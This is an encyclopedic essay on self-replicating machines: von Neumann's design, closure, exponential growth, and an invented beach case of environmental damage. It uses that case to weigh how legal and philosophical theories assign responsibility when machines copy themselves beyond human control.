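# Self-replicating machines, environmental harm and human responsibility

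## What a self-replicating machine is, and what it means to take people out of the loop

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself that can make further copies. It may work from finished parts people give it or from raw materials it finds. Engineers have so far built only partial versions, but the idea has a long history and a fairly well-developed theory. Such machines raise an unusual question about responsibility, because a decision to build and release one could lead to millions that no person made.

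In their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) trace the idea of self-replicating machines to the late seventeenth century, when readers of Descartes were arguing over whether animals are machines. Bernard de Fontenelle objected in 1683 that two dog-machines left side by side will eventually produce a third, while two watches never will. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could reproduce itself, and in 1956 Edward F. Moore, another mathematician, proposed using such machines to make money. Later designs ranged from factories on the Moon to machines of molecular size. The molecular designs led to fears of "grey goo", in which microscopic replicators consume the living world to make more of themselves.

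Suppose such machines damaged a forest or a coastline. One view is that the people who released the first machine did the damage, as with any other pollution. Another is that copying without human help creates a separate kind of hazard, which ordinary ideas of blame fit badly. A third is that people remain responsible for the design of the copying process, but not for each machine it produces. Taylor and Dorin thought a complete self-replicating machine unlikely in the near term, but expected significant progress over several decades. They also warned that replicators, large or microscopic, carried a substantial risk of catastrophic environmental damage.

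### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann asked how living things can produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated, when a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another must hold a complete description of it as well as rules for building it, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited from his lectures and manuscripts after his death, von Neumann argued that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to make machines as complicated as itself or more so. Below that minimum, it can make only simpler ones. He had no good estimate of the minimum but guessed that, with simple parts, it ran into the millions.

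To study machines above the threshold he imagined a large container in which simple parts float about in practically unlimited supply. There are girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut a joint, and a few elements that handle signals. The machine floats among them, catches the parts that bump into it, tests what each one is, and joins them together. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out its four components:

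- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which switches the constructor and the copier on in turn;
- a stored description, written f(A + B + C), which explains how to build a constructor, a copier and a controller.

The whole machine is therefore (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). Replication begins when the controller switches on the copier, which copies the description. The controller then switches on the constructor, which reads the description as instructions, builds a new constructor, copier and controller, and attaches the copy of the description to them. The result is another (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), which can replicate in the same way.

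Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, once as instructions for building the working parts and once as data to copy. The description covers only those working parts. If it had to cover the entire machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells. Ribosomes and their supporting machinery act as the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase as the copier, molecules that switch genes on and off as the controller, and DNA as the description. Freitas and Merkle add that the match is incomplete, since cells contain much more.

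If the designer in this scheme adds instructions for some further device D to the description, every descendant will carry both D and the instructions for building it. D might be a smelter, which is how a self-replicating machine becomes a factory, or it might be an off-switch. This matters for responsibility because, provided the copying is accurate, what the designer includes or leaves out affects machines the designer will never see.

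Von Neumann settled the logic of self-replication, but he set aside the supply of fuel and energy, intending to return to it, and his design could not repair itself. He also warned that anyone who chooses parts that are too large and too capable has assumed what they set out to explain. This warning helps in judging later claims. For example, a robot that clicks a battery into an otherwise finished robot has, in a sense, copied itself, but nearly all the work went into making the part it was given.

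### Three grades of replication

Taylor and Dorin point out that no system is strictly *self*-reproducing, because copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. Whether a machine is harmless or worrying depends largely on how much the environment has to provide.

Autoproductive systems are at the modest end of the range. The nanotechnology researchers Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler use the term for equipment that can help make a duplicate of itself but needs substantial outside help. A blacksmith's tools are the standard example. One hammer, anvil and pair of tongs are enough to make a second set, but a smith has to do the forging and somebody has to bring the iron and charcoal.

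Other systems do copy themselves, in settings that people have prepared. In 1957 Lionel Penrose described wooden blocks of two shapes that could hook together in two different ways. Loose blocks in a narrow channel never linked, however much he shook it. Once he added a single linked pair, blocks that knocked against it tilted and hooked together in the same arrangement. A pair linked the other way produced pairs of its own kind. A year later Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway, on which two coupled cars in a siding selected passing cars from the main line and assembled them into a second pair on the next siding. Both systems replicate, but only within their apparatus, and Jacobson admitted that his environment was extremely arbitrary.

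A free-range replicator copies itself in an unprepared environment from what it finds there, as weeds and bacteria do. No such machine has been built, and the clearest early example is a proposal, Moore's "artificial living plant", which would sit on a seashore and build copies of itself from air, sand and seawater.

Engineers distinguish these grades by closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a machine can supply without outside help. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse was considering closure in 1957 when he asked what the simplest workshop would be from which a complete industrial plant could grow. The workshop would need enough different machines to make every machine in it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* divides closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way its construction requires, energy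 closure if it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure if it can direct all the processes involved. The book cites the factory system of the United States as proof that full closure in materials and energy is possible. The example supports that claim for a continental economy with millions of workers, but not for a single machine working alone.

Closure can also be partial, and Freitas treated it as a quantity in his design for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Even a small missing fraction can be important. A ten-tonne machine might make 99 per cent of itself by weight and import the remaining 100 kilograms, such as its electronics. Four thousand copies would need about 400 tonnes of imports, and a billion would need 100 million tonnes. Whoever supplies the electronics can halt the whole population by stopping deliveries.

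### Labour, supplies and permission

People who worry about self-replicating machines often say that the danger begins when there is no longer a "human in the loop". The phrase can mean any of three things: that each round of copying requires human labour, supplies that humans provide, or human permission. A machine can stop depending on any one of these and still depend on the others.

Von Neumann's own machine finds, sorts and joins its parts unaided, but somebody has to keep the container stocked, and the machine stops when the parts run out. A lunar factory could instead make its entire structure from lunar soil while operators on Earth steer its diggers and arms by remote control. It would need no human supplies but a great deal of human work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would still count it as self-replicating, because its definition depends on whether a system produces all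 of its own structure, not on who controls it. That definition is sensible for engineering, but it leaves out control, which matters most when deciding who is responsible. An operator who controls the making of every copy is about as responsible as anyone could be.

Machines can still need people's permission to copy themselves after they no longer need human labour or supplies. Under what engineers call a broadcast architecture, the machines act on instructions sent from outside and do not carry a full set of their own. In von Neumann's terms, people keep the description and send it out one step at a time. If the transmission stops, the machines stop copying themselves, even where sunlight and raw material are plentiful. Freitas and Merkle, who recommend this arrangement for molecular manufacturing, judge that it "virtually eliminates" the chance of copying outside a tightly controlled and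 artificial setting. They are reasoning from the design and do not report a trial, but the logic is sound as long as no machine acquires a complete description of its own.

Permission can also be the first of the three to be removed. If an inventor publishes the plans of a machine that helps build its own successors, anyone with a free weekend and some bought parts can make another without needing the inventor's permission. The builder's permission is still needed, because the builder has to decide to do the work.

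That last case shows how the three conditions are connected in practice. While a machine depends on human labour or supplies, the people providing them can stop the copying by withholding them, so it in effect needs their permission, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Once it needs neither, people have a say only if somebody designed in a means of control and it still works several thousand copies later. People are fully "out of the loop" when the machine needs no human labour, supplies or permission.

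### Moore's harvest and the arithmetic of doubling

The case for building such a machine is that it would multiply. Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants* (*Scientific American*), thought von Neumann's machine would never be built because its only use was as a demonstration. Moore's own machine would take magnesium, chlorine and other elements from seawater, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and silicon from the beach. Sunlight would power it, through a solar battery or a steam engine. It would refine these materials, make them into wires, gears, relays and tanks, and assemble a duplicate. The owners would then harvest the machines for their materials, so one made largely of magnesium would be harvested for its magnesium. Moore estimated that designing one would take $50 million to $75 million and five to ten years if the chemistry proved simple, and hundreds of millions of dollars and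 perhaps decades if it did not.

Moore conceded that an automatic factory would be easier to design. But a factory produces goods at a constant rate, while the artificial plants would multiply. If every machine makes one copy in each round and none fails, the population doubles every round, so one machine becomes 4,096 after twelve rounds and 1,073,741,824 after thirty. Moore considered a doubling time of six months or a year very successful. At one year per round, there would be more than a billion machines after thirty years.

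After each round, half of the machines are new, so most of the growth happens at the end, when the numbers are already large. The original machine makes only twelve copies in twelve rounds, and its descendants make the other 4,083. Breakdowns slow the growth, but it remains exponential. If a tenth of all machines, old and new, failed in every round, the population would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of two, and twelve rounds would still yield more than 1,100.

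Doubling, however, assumes that every machine can keep finding material, energy and room, which stops being true when machines crowd together. If each machine occupies one square plot of ground and can copy itself only into an empty plot beside it, those in the middle soon run out of room and only those at the edge can copy. The total number of machines grows with the area of the patch, but the number able to copy grows only with its perimeter. A patch that starts with one machine and spreads one plot per round in each of the four directions holds at most 313 machines after twelve rounds and 1,861 after thirty. The limit first matters in the seventh round, when doubling would produce 128 machines but there is room for only 113. Along a narrow beach, where the machines can spread only at the two ends, the maximum is 25 after twelve rounds and 61 after thirty.

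Moore saw that machines that stayed where they were built would block one another's sunlight, and the population would "choke itself to death". He proposed giving each one wheels or a propeller, much as plants have ways of scattering their seeds, and perhaps a tendency to migrate like lemmings to a chosen place for harvesting. If the machines in the middle can move away, the population can again come close to doubling until it fills the whole habitat. Moving would also carry the machines along the coast to places where nobody had agreed to have them.

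### A case on a beach

This case is invented, but most of its technical details come from Moore. A firm places one machine, under licence, on a beach in its own country. The machine builds a copy of itself every six months from sea minerals and sunlight, and each copy does the same and has a propeller to move to clear water. The firm puts off its first harvest because it wants a large crop. After six years and twelve rounds of copying, there are 4,096 machines. The home shore is full, so the 2,048 machines built in the last round travel to a neighbouring country, where they strip sand from the beaches and shade out the seagrass in the shallows. Every copy is exact, as Moore advised, and nothing has malfunctioned. No person built the machines now on the neighbour's coast or sent them there.

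Moore partly anticipated such trouble. He wrote that the plants would need international controls and designated areas for production and harvesting, and that ecologists would worry about competition with natural plants for sunlight. He did not discuss who would be responsible if the controls failed. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, suggested in 1972 that people might restrict self-reproducing machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons and leave the gathering of minerals to corals and oysters. That would avoid the problem, but people would give up what the machines could harvest.

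Who is responsible for the damage to the coast? The engineers can reply that they wrote a description six years ago and that every machine has followed it. The firm can reply that it built one machine, which never left the beach. The licensing authority approved only that machine, on its own side of the border. We usually hold people responsible for harm when they caused it, could have foreseen it and had some control over whether it happened. Here the causes are clear, and the number of machines was foreseeable because it kept doubling, though the exact place where they would do damage may not have been. Control is harder to establish. If each copy had needed a cartridge from the firm, the firm would have shipped 4,095 cartridges, and few people would hesitate to blame it. The same would be true if the machines had needed a permission signal that the firm renewed every six months. But they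 needed no human labour, supplies or permission, so the firm's last clear act of control was putting the first machine on the sand. Some philosophers think cases like this can leave a responsibility gap, a serious harm for which someone should answer but nobody meets the usual conditions.

"Responsible" can also refer to the past or the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for harm already done, which may involve blame, punishment or paying for repairs. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm by limiting the design, watching the population or collecting the machines. The two may fall on different parties. The firm may have gone bankrupt in the fourth year, leaving nobody to pay for the seagrass, while the licensing state, perhaps less to blame, has the only ships that could collect the machines.

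They also differ in urgency, because blame can wait for an inquiry, but the duty to prevent further harm takes more work to fulfil with every round of copying. There were 64 machines to collect after three years, and there are 4,096 after six. If the new coast has room for them, there will be 8,192 six months later.

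## The view that the machines only extend what people do

On the first of the three views, the firm on the beach is responsible for thousands of machines, even though it built only one itself, because it started a process that it expected to produce them. The case for this view has an engineering part, about whether a dangerous replicator could arise by accident, and a moral part, about whether copying by a machine can relieve people of responsibility for the results of their actions.

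### Why somebody would have to build a runaway on purpose

Drexler raised the fear of grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and did more than anyone to spread it. In June 2004, he and Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturers do not need self-replicating machines and have little reason to build a dangerous one.

Their argument starts from a manufacturer's wish to make precise goods in large quantities at low cost. Early proposals followed biology, with microscopic machines that would multiply like cells and then make the product. *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, traces the early focus on replication to that biological model. By 1992 Drexler had moved to a design for a desktop-sized factory. Tiny tools make small parts and pass them to larger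 tools, which join them into larger parts, much as conveyor belts and assembly robots do in a car plant.

Such a factory works best if it relies on outside systems for several jobs. It takes in purified feedstock, because refining raw material inside every microscopic tool would be wasteful. It gets its instructions from an outside computer, as in a broadcast architecture. The tools stay fixed to a frame, because each part has to arrive in exactly the right place. A tool removed from the frame would be inert, and the Foresight Institute compares it to a light bulb out of its socket.

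Unlike this factory, a free-range replicator would have to move to fresh material, carry a full description of itself, and turn whatever it found, whether soil, wood or seawater, into usable parts. These abilities are hard to design and don't improve the product. Phoenix and Drexler therefore expected a runaway replicator to come only from deliberate and difficult engineering. They accepted that the laws of physics allow one, and called for a ban on building anything like it.

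The factory can still multiply, since it can make the parts for another factory. Machines can grow exponentially in number while still depending on people. Freitas and Merkle describe a small-scale version, in which robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The arms would stop without ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, and they call the arrangement "inherently safe".

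The claim that nobody would want a free-range replicator is weaker for machines that work in remote places. A desktop factory can be supplied with purified chemicals cheaply, but on the Moon or in the open sea, supplying the machine may be the largest expense. Moore's artificial plants were attractive because they would find their own materials. The firm on the beach also had a commercial reason to give its machine a propeller, a stored description and a chemical plant, so there is demand for such machines. But somebody still has to design all three features and put them in, and that half of the argument matters more for questions of responsibility.

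### What Drexler feared instead

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a British newspaper that same month, Drexler (2004) explained why he had raised the alarm. He had worried that people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks, so he sketched a worst case. He expected some discomfort, but not that swarms of "nanobugs" would dominate the public's idea of the subject, or that researchers in loosely related fields would distance themselves from grey goo by wrongly denying that the original ideas were sound.

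Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have described the risks but used a less catchy name than "grey goo". He suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he thought would have attracted less attention. The words "deliberately engineered" also place responsibility on the engineer. He would also have introduced the desktop factory sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

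His emphasis changed less than some newspapers reported. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning of powerful weapons. He believed the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for money and power. Weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, so he and Phoenix treated the problem as one of arms control.

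The same reasoning applies to environmental harm. Even if no machine escaped or malfunctioned, a factory that can help build more factories could strip large areas of land for feedstock and bury others under discarded products, just by filling orders. The damage would come from demand, as it does with existing industries, though perhaps much faster. If this is the more likely danger, a policy aimed only at escaped machines would not prevent most of the harm.

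### Where a chain of causes breaks

Suppose, however, that somebody does build a free-range replicator. Whether the builder caused what the later copies do depends on how far we trace the consequences of an act. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known answer in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought courts rely on much the same idea of a cause as everybody else, and they tried to make that idea explicit.

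Any harm depends on many conditions. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) summarises their account of which ones we call causes. A house would not have burned down without oxygen or without the arsonist's match, yet we call only the match a cause, because oxygen is a normal part of the setting. We usually pick out a voluntary act or something abnormal. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, a leak of oxygen could be the cause of a fire.

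Hart and Honoré held that we normally stop tracing a cause's effects at a later voluntary act or a coincidence. If A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and B, acting alone, deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, then B caused the forest fire and A did not. If A knocks B down and a tree happens to fall at that moment and kill B, A caused the bruises but not the death. An ordinary breeze does not stop the tracing. In the forest-fire example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a set of teaching notes, the breeze that spreads the flames is only a circumstance through which we trace the fire back to the person who lit it.

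Copying by a machine looks much more like the breeze than like the petrol. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a case about a drug user who injected himself, the House of Lords adopted Hart and Honoré's test for an intervening act, which must be "free, deliberate, and informed". A machine that carries out its stored description does not meet this test. The copying is not a coincidence either. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe a coincidence as a very unlikely combination of independent events that matters to the outcome and that nobody contrived. Copying matters to the outcome, but everyone expected it, the designer contrived it, and each copy depends on the one before.

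Like a self-replicating machine, fire spreads by producing more of itself. If an arsonist lights one bush and the fire spreads to others, nobody thinks that the arsonist burned only the first. Unlike fire, the machine passes on a design, but its copies no more choose to follow that design than a bush chooses to catch fire.

Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports this account's two main principles, which concern abnormality and choice. Critics have found the details less satisfactory. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, points out that a police officer who fires at a gunman and kills the gunman's human shield acts deliberately enough to be liable for negligence, yet courts still attribute the death to the gunman. Cases like this suggest that later human acts break the chain of causation less often than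 the account implies. People who start a chain of events would then be responsible for more of what follows, which does not weaken the view that the machines only extend what people do.

Lipton describes a driver who speeds, slows down, and then collides with a lorry at a junction he would have reached at a safer moment if he had not sped. The speeding was necessary for the collision, but Lipton argues that it was not a cause because it did not make a collision any more likely. Releasing a replicator passes this stricter test, because without the release there would have been no chance of such machines being on the coast.

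### Wiener's sorcerer and Johnson's landmine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), thought that machines could reproduce, and he sketched a method unlike von Neumann's. He treated a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In his method, random electrical noise goes into both a machine of unknown construction and a set of simple circuits whose behaviour is known. Multiplying the machine's output by each circuit's output and averaging the product over time shows how much of each circuit is needed to imitate the machine. These measurements can set the dials of a blank machine without anyone reading them, and the blank machine then behaves like the original. Any copy can serve as the next original, so copying errors can pass to later copies.

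Wiener did not think that this excused people. He described a type of engineer or manager, the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines partly because they can be blamed. Such a person wants to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to chance, a superior, or a device that nobody fully understands but everybody considers objective. Wiener compared this to issuing blank cartridges to a firing squad. He admitted that the motive is hard to prove in any particular case. A manager may be honest about not understanding a machine, but is still the one who handed over the decision.

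Wiener also warned that machines, like magic in folk tales, give people what they ask for, whether or not it is what they want. In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom does exactly as it was told, but the boy cannot remember how to stop it. Wiener concluded that people who build goal-seeking machines have to think the whole process through in advance, because they may not be able to correct it later.

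The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that a machine cannot take the blame because it is not a moral agent. On the traditional view of action, somebody acts when an internal mental state, including an intention to act, causes an outward movement that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers meet most of these conditions, since their internal states cause outward behaviour that can hurt people. But Johnson holds that they lack mental states and the freedom from which an intention to act arises.

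Johnson also denies that computer systems are morally neutral. People make artefacts to respond in certain ways, unlike rocks, which natural forces shape. She therefore calls computer systems "moral entities" and holds that any moral assessment should include the designer, the artefact and the user. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended that death, and it exploded without anyone operating it. But their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under a child's weight.

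The mine is not a perfect comparison for a replicator, because soldiers laid the mine where it killed, whereas nobody put a machine on the neighbour's coast. Most of the machines there also had no human maker. Johnson's account can still cover them, since she counts future computer systems as human products even when people produce them only indirectly. A second-generation machine is also identical to a first-generation one, so it is hard to see why it should be more like a rock. Johnson thinks treating machines as independent agents is dangerous, because it encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic and discourages them from intervening.

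### The beach again

This makes the firm's argument fairly easy to answer. Its machines copied themselves because the firm chose machines that do so, and they reached the neighbour's coast because the firm gave them propellers to find clear water. The home shore predictably became crowded because the firm put off the harvest. The fragility of the seagrass does not help the firm either, since Hart and Honoré treat an existing weakness, such as a victim's thin skull, as part of the setting. The only new human decisions between the first machine and the bare beaches were the firm's own repeated decisions not to harvest.

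The firm could have a better defence if the machines had no propellers and a freak wave carried them across the border, because it could then call the wave a coincidence. It could not do so if it had released the machines knowing that the wave was coming. Hart and Honoré say the same of someone who lights a fire after a reliable forecast of a hurricane.

The engineers are in a slightly different position, because the firm decided to release the machine after they had designed it. But they designed it for a beach, at the firm's request, and worked with the firm throughout. If they had been independent inventors who sold the design for use in a sealed tank, the firm's choice to put the machine on an open beach might have broken the chain of causation. The licensing authority built nothing, but it approved a machine whose purpose was to multiply, so its complaint that it approved only one is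 about as weak as the firm's.

### Many generations and many owners

One objection is that responsibility must weaken over time. Twelve rounds of copying separate the first machine from the newest ones, and lawyers recognise that some consequences are too remote. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the law*, includes among the proposed limits on responsibility the idea that a causal link can peter out over many steps. With replicators, though, the effect grows at each step. The twelfth round of copying follows from the design exactly as the first did, and it produces 2,048 machines instead of one. So if distance weakens responsibility here, the number of steps alone cannot be the reason.

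New owners are harder for this view to explain than new generations of machines, because owners make choices. If the firm sells its 64 machines after three years to 64 buyers, who each leave one on the beach, each buyer will have 64 machines three years later. Then 32 of each buyer's machines, 2,048 in all, will travel to the neighbour's coast. Under two exceptions that Hart and Honoré made, the buyers' voluntary decisions do not relieve the firm of responsibility. The exceptions cover a person who induces the later act and one who provides an opportunity that people are known to exploit. A firm that sells self-copying machines to people who want more of them does both.

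Each buyer can also argue that their purchase made no difference. Suppose the seagrass dies only if at least 1,000 machines arrive. Any one buyer can say that without their 32 machines there would still have been 2,016, and the seagrass would have died anyway. All 64 can say this, with the absurd result that nobody killed it. This result comes from asking only whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an alternative test, which asks whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the harm. Any 32 buyers account for 1,024 machines, which is enough, but without one of those buyers there would be only 992. Every buyer belongs to such a set, so by this test every buyer is a cause.

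Critics object that this second test relies on dependable generalisations, which are rare outside inorganic physical processes. Machines that copy themselves to a fixed design are about as dependable as causes get, though the seagrass may not respond as dependably. The test also does not settle how much each buyer should pay. According to the entry, being one of several causes is enough in most legal contexts to make a party responsible for the whole harm.

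Large numbers of machines do create a problem of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system of people and machines becomes, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. If identical machines from 64 families mix in the same bay, nobody may be able to tell whose machines stripped which beach. A serial number passed from each machine to its copies would largely solve this problem, but somebody has to decide to include it.

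### Harm that nobody foresaw

The answer to the second objection is less complete. Suppose the machines shed a compound that no chemist knew to be harmful. A single machine had done no measurable damage, but once thousands share a bay, the compound kills young shellfish. Did the firm cause the deaths, and is it to blame?

An act can cause harm that nobody foresaw. Hart and Honoré observed that if smoking causes lung cancer, it also caused the cancers of people who smoked before anyone suspected it. Blame is a separate question, and Johnson's account of it creates a difficulty for her. She accepts the traditional rule that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. But she also discusses a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns better ways to break in. She says that its designer and user are engaging in "risky behavior", and that it makes no difference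 if they do not know exactly what the program does.

The two claims are consistent if the firm's fault was releasing something whose effects it knew it did not understand. The firm had watched one machine and planned for thousands. Even without knowing about the compound, it knew that it had never tested a crowded bay. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, given a fault of this kind, it can be reasonable to make the party at fault bear the risk that harm of the expected type turns out worse than anyone could have predicted. This seems fair here because dead shellfish are a similar enough harm to shaded seagrass.

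A more careful firm might have kept thousands of machines in a closed lagoon for years and found nothing wrong. If the machines later did harm of a kind that nobody had imagined, nobody would be to blame. A defender of this view can accept that, because the excuse does not depend on replication and would apply equally to a conventional chemical plant.

But the owner of the chemical plant can close it as soon as somebody discovers the poison. Wiener wrote that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting course, and that he would hate to ride in a self-driving car without a handle for taking over. The machines on the beach have no control of that kind, so after the harm was discovered, the firm would know exactly what it was causing but could not simply switch the machines off.

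## The view that replication creates a hazard of its own kind

Some writers think that self-replicating machines would regularly put people in the unusual position of knowing what harm they are doing and being unable to stop. These writers accept that somebody has to build the first machine, but they think the danger differs in kind from that of a dirty factory or a bomb, and that people should treat it differently from the start.

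### From Butler's letter to Drexler's bacteria

This fear is older than the theory of self-replicating machines. The English writer Samuel Butler set out a version of it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people much as animals are shaped by natural selection. He expected machines to succeed us as rulers of the Earth and to keep us much as we keep horses and dogs. He thought they would probably treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young.

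Butler was half joking, but he saw that this arrangement depended on machines having no reproductive organs, which left them "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He wavered over whether this dependence would last, writing first that people would always build the young machines and, a few sentences later, that machines might eventually do it themselves, because people had an interest in helping them. He thought nothing would please us more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they had already lost control.

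Freitas and Merkle find similar fears among writers in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s. Drexler's warning in *Engines of Creation* was more specific about how the damage would happen. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes the main passage. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986. Even these could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria" would be worse, because they could eat almost anything, spread like pollen on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

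Both machines can do harm without malfunctioning or attacking anybody. The artificial plant takes ground and light from whatever was using them, as the machines on the beach take them from the seagrass. Drexler added that a replicator might be superior to living things "in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable.

He also wrote that the disaster could begin with a simple laboratory accident. He and Phoenix later rejected that part of the warning, and Freitas had already, in 2000, judged an accidental origin highly unlikely. But the artificial plants would crowd out real plants just the same if somebody built and released them on purpose.

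### Joy's comparison with the bomb

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified destructive self-replication as his main concern. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* the same year, Casey Walker asked him what difference self-replication made. Joy contrasted a bomb, which people make in a factory and somebody else sets off, with a flu virus, which copies itself in each person it infects and passes to the next. He said a robot that could copy itself would be almost like a wild species, such as the rabbit. It would spread until it reached some limit and might be impossible to get rid of. The harm could therefore go "far beyond the scale of the initial act".

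The damage from a replicator depends mostly on how much suitable habitat its descendants can reach, whereas the builders of a hydrogen bomb determine roughly how much damage it can do. Joy was not claiming that replicators must do more damage than nuclear weapons, since one machine on a beach can destroy very little compared with a bomb that can destroy a city.

Joy also contrasted self-replicating technology with the environmental damage that people already do. Each person uses a reasonable amount of material and energy, but their combined use harms the atmosphere and drives species extinct. He called this an indirect threat from collective behaviour. With self-replicating technology, he argued, one person or company could directly cause harm on the same scale. He worried less about a villain than about "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw,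 as in the case of the firm on the beach.

Joy also thought the new technologies would be easier to obtain. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the text of a 1999 talk, Joy (2000) points out that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or rare knowledge and facilities, whereas small groups would be able to use their successors. This worry is separate from self-replication, although Joy treated the two as one. Moore's self-copying artificial plant would not be easy to obtain, at $50 million or more, while a cheap poison that cannot copy itself could be.

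### The argument step by step

The case for a separate kind of hazard, as Butler, Drexler and Joy leave it, comes to this:

1. The harm a replicator can do has no fixed relation to the size of the act that released it, because the copies make further copies.
2. The copying continues after the maker has got what they wanted, lost interest or died.
3. Once the copies have spread, there is no single point at which anybody can stop them.
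4. People usually control a dangerous technology by limiting how much of it they make, abandoning it when it stops being useful, or shutting it down at its source. None of these methods would work on a replicator that had spread.
5. Such a machine is therefore a hazard of its own kind, and people need to deal with it before they release it.

Replication can undo a clean-up that misses even a few machines. Spilled oil does not multiply, so a crew that recovers 99 per cent of a 10,000-tonne tanker spill has removed nearly all of the problem. But if the two countries in the beach case recover 99 per cent of the 4,096 machines, 41 will remain. If those have room to go on doubling every six months, there will be 5,248 after three and a half years, more than before the clean-up. Joy similarly argued that a defence against engineered viruses has to stop every one of them.

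Fire is a harder comparison for this view because there, too, a small act can cause great harm, as when a single match burns down a forest. But a fire goes out once it has used up its fuel, whereas the machines on the beach run on sunlight and seawater, which do not run out. A population of them that has filled its habitat can therefore stay there indefinitely.

It will also stay there even if nobody has a use for it. An ordinary mine closes when the price of magnesium falls below the cost of extracting it. The machines have no wages or fuel bills, so they would go on extracting magnesium that nobody wanted to buy. Johnson's landmine also outlasts its purpose, but it can explode only once and cannot make more landmines.

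The claim that there is no single point at which to stop the copying is more open to challenge, because copying that depends on a broadcast transmitter or a warehouse of cartridges could be stopped there. The argument therefore covers only machines that copy themselves without any human involvement. People who hold this view can accept that limit, since those are the machines they were worried about.

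Joy's own examples suggest that if replicators are a separate kind of hazard, that kind already includes living things. Influenza and rabbits spread, persist beyond any human purpose and are hard to remove. Self-replicating machines would still be new to engineering, where makers have always been able to count on a product's numbers not increasing after the factory closes.

### Arendt on starting what nobody can finish

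The political thinker Hannah Arendt divided human activity into labour, work and action, and action is one way to describe what the firm did when it put the first machine on the sand. The Hannah Arendt Center's *What Would an Arendtian Naturalism Look Like* (2024) describes the capacity behind action as the ability to do something unpredictable and start a new process. The introduction to Arendt's *The Human Condition* adds that the results of action are unpredictable because they arise from dealings among many people, each of whom can also start something new.

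Building a machine usually looks like work in Arendt's scheme. Carpenters who make a table know what they are making and when it is finished. Releasing a replicator is more like action, because the engineers finish one machine but start a process that nobody can finish. Arendt was uneasy about modern science's interference in natural processes, and a replicator that competes with seagrass for light interferes in one for as long as its descendants survive.

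The comparison holds only in part, because Arendt traced unpredictability in politics to other people's freedom, and the machines on the beach have none. Still, nobody can predict where the machines will drift or what they will do to the places they reach, as with the compound that killed young shellfish. Her account therefore supports the claim that the effects of release can be unforeseeable and hard to undo, but it gives no reason to think that the machines themselves are doing anything unexpected.

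### Is anyone still in control?

Losing control of a machine may affect who is responsible for it as well as how safe it is. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps usually have in mind machines that learn from experience. They assume that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling a machine requires being able to predict roughly what it will do. The programmer of a learning machine writes the procedure by which it learns, but neither the programmer nor the owner can tell what it will have learned after a year of use. If it then kills somebody even though both took every reasonable care, it seems unfair to blame either of them. It also seems pointless to blame the machine, which cannot feel guilt or suffer a punishment, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

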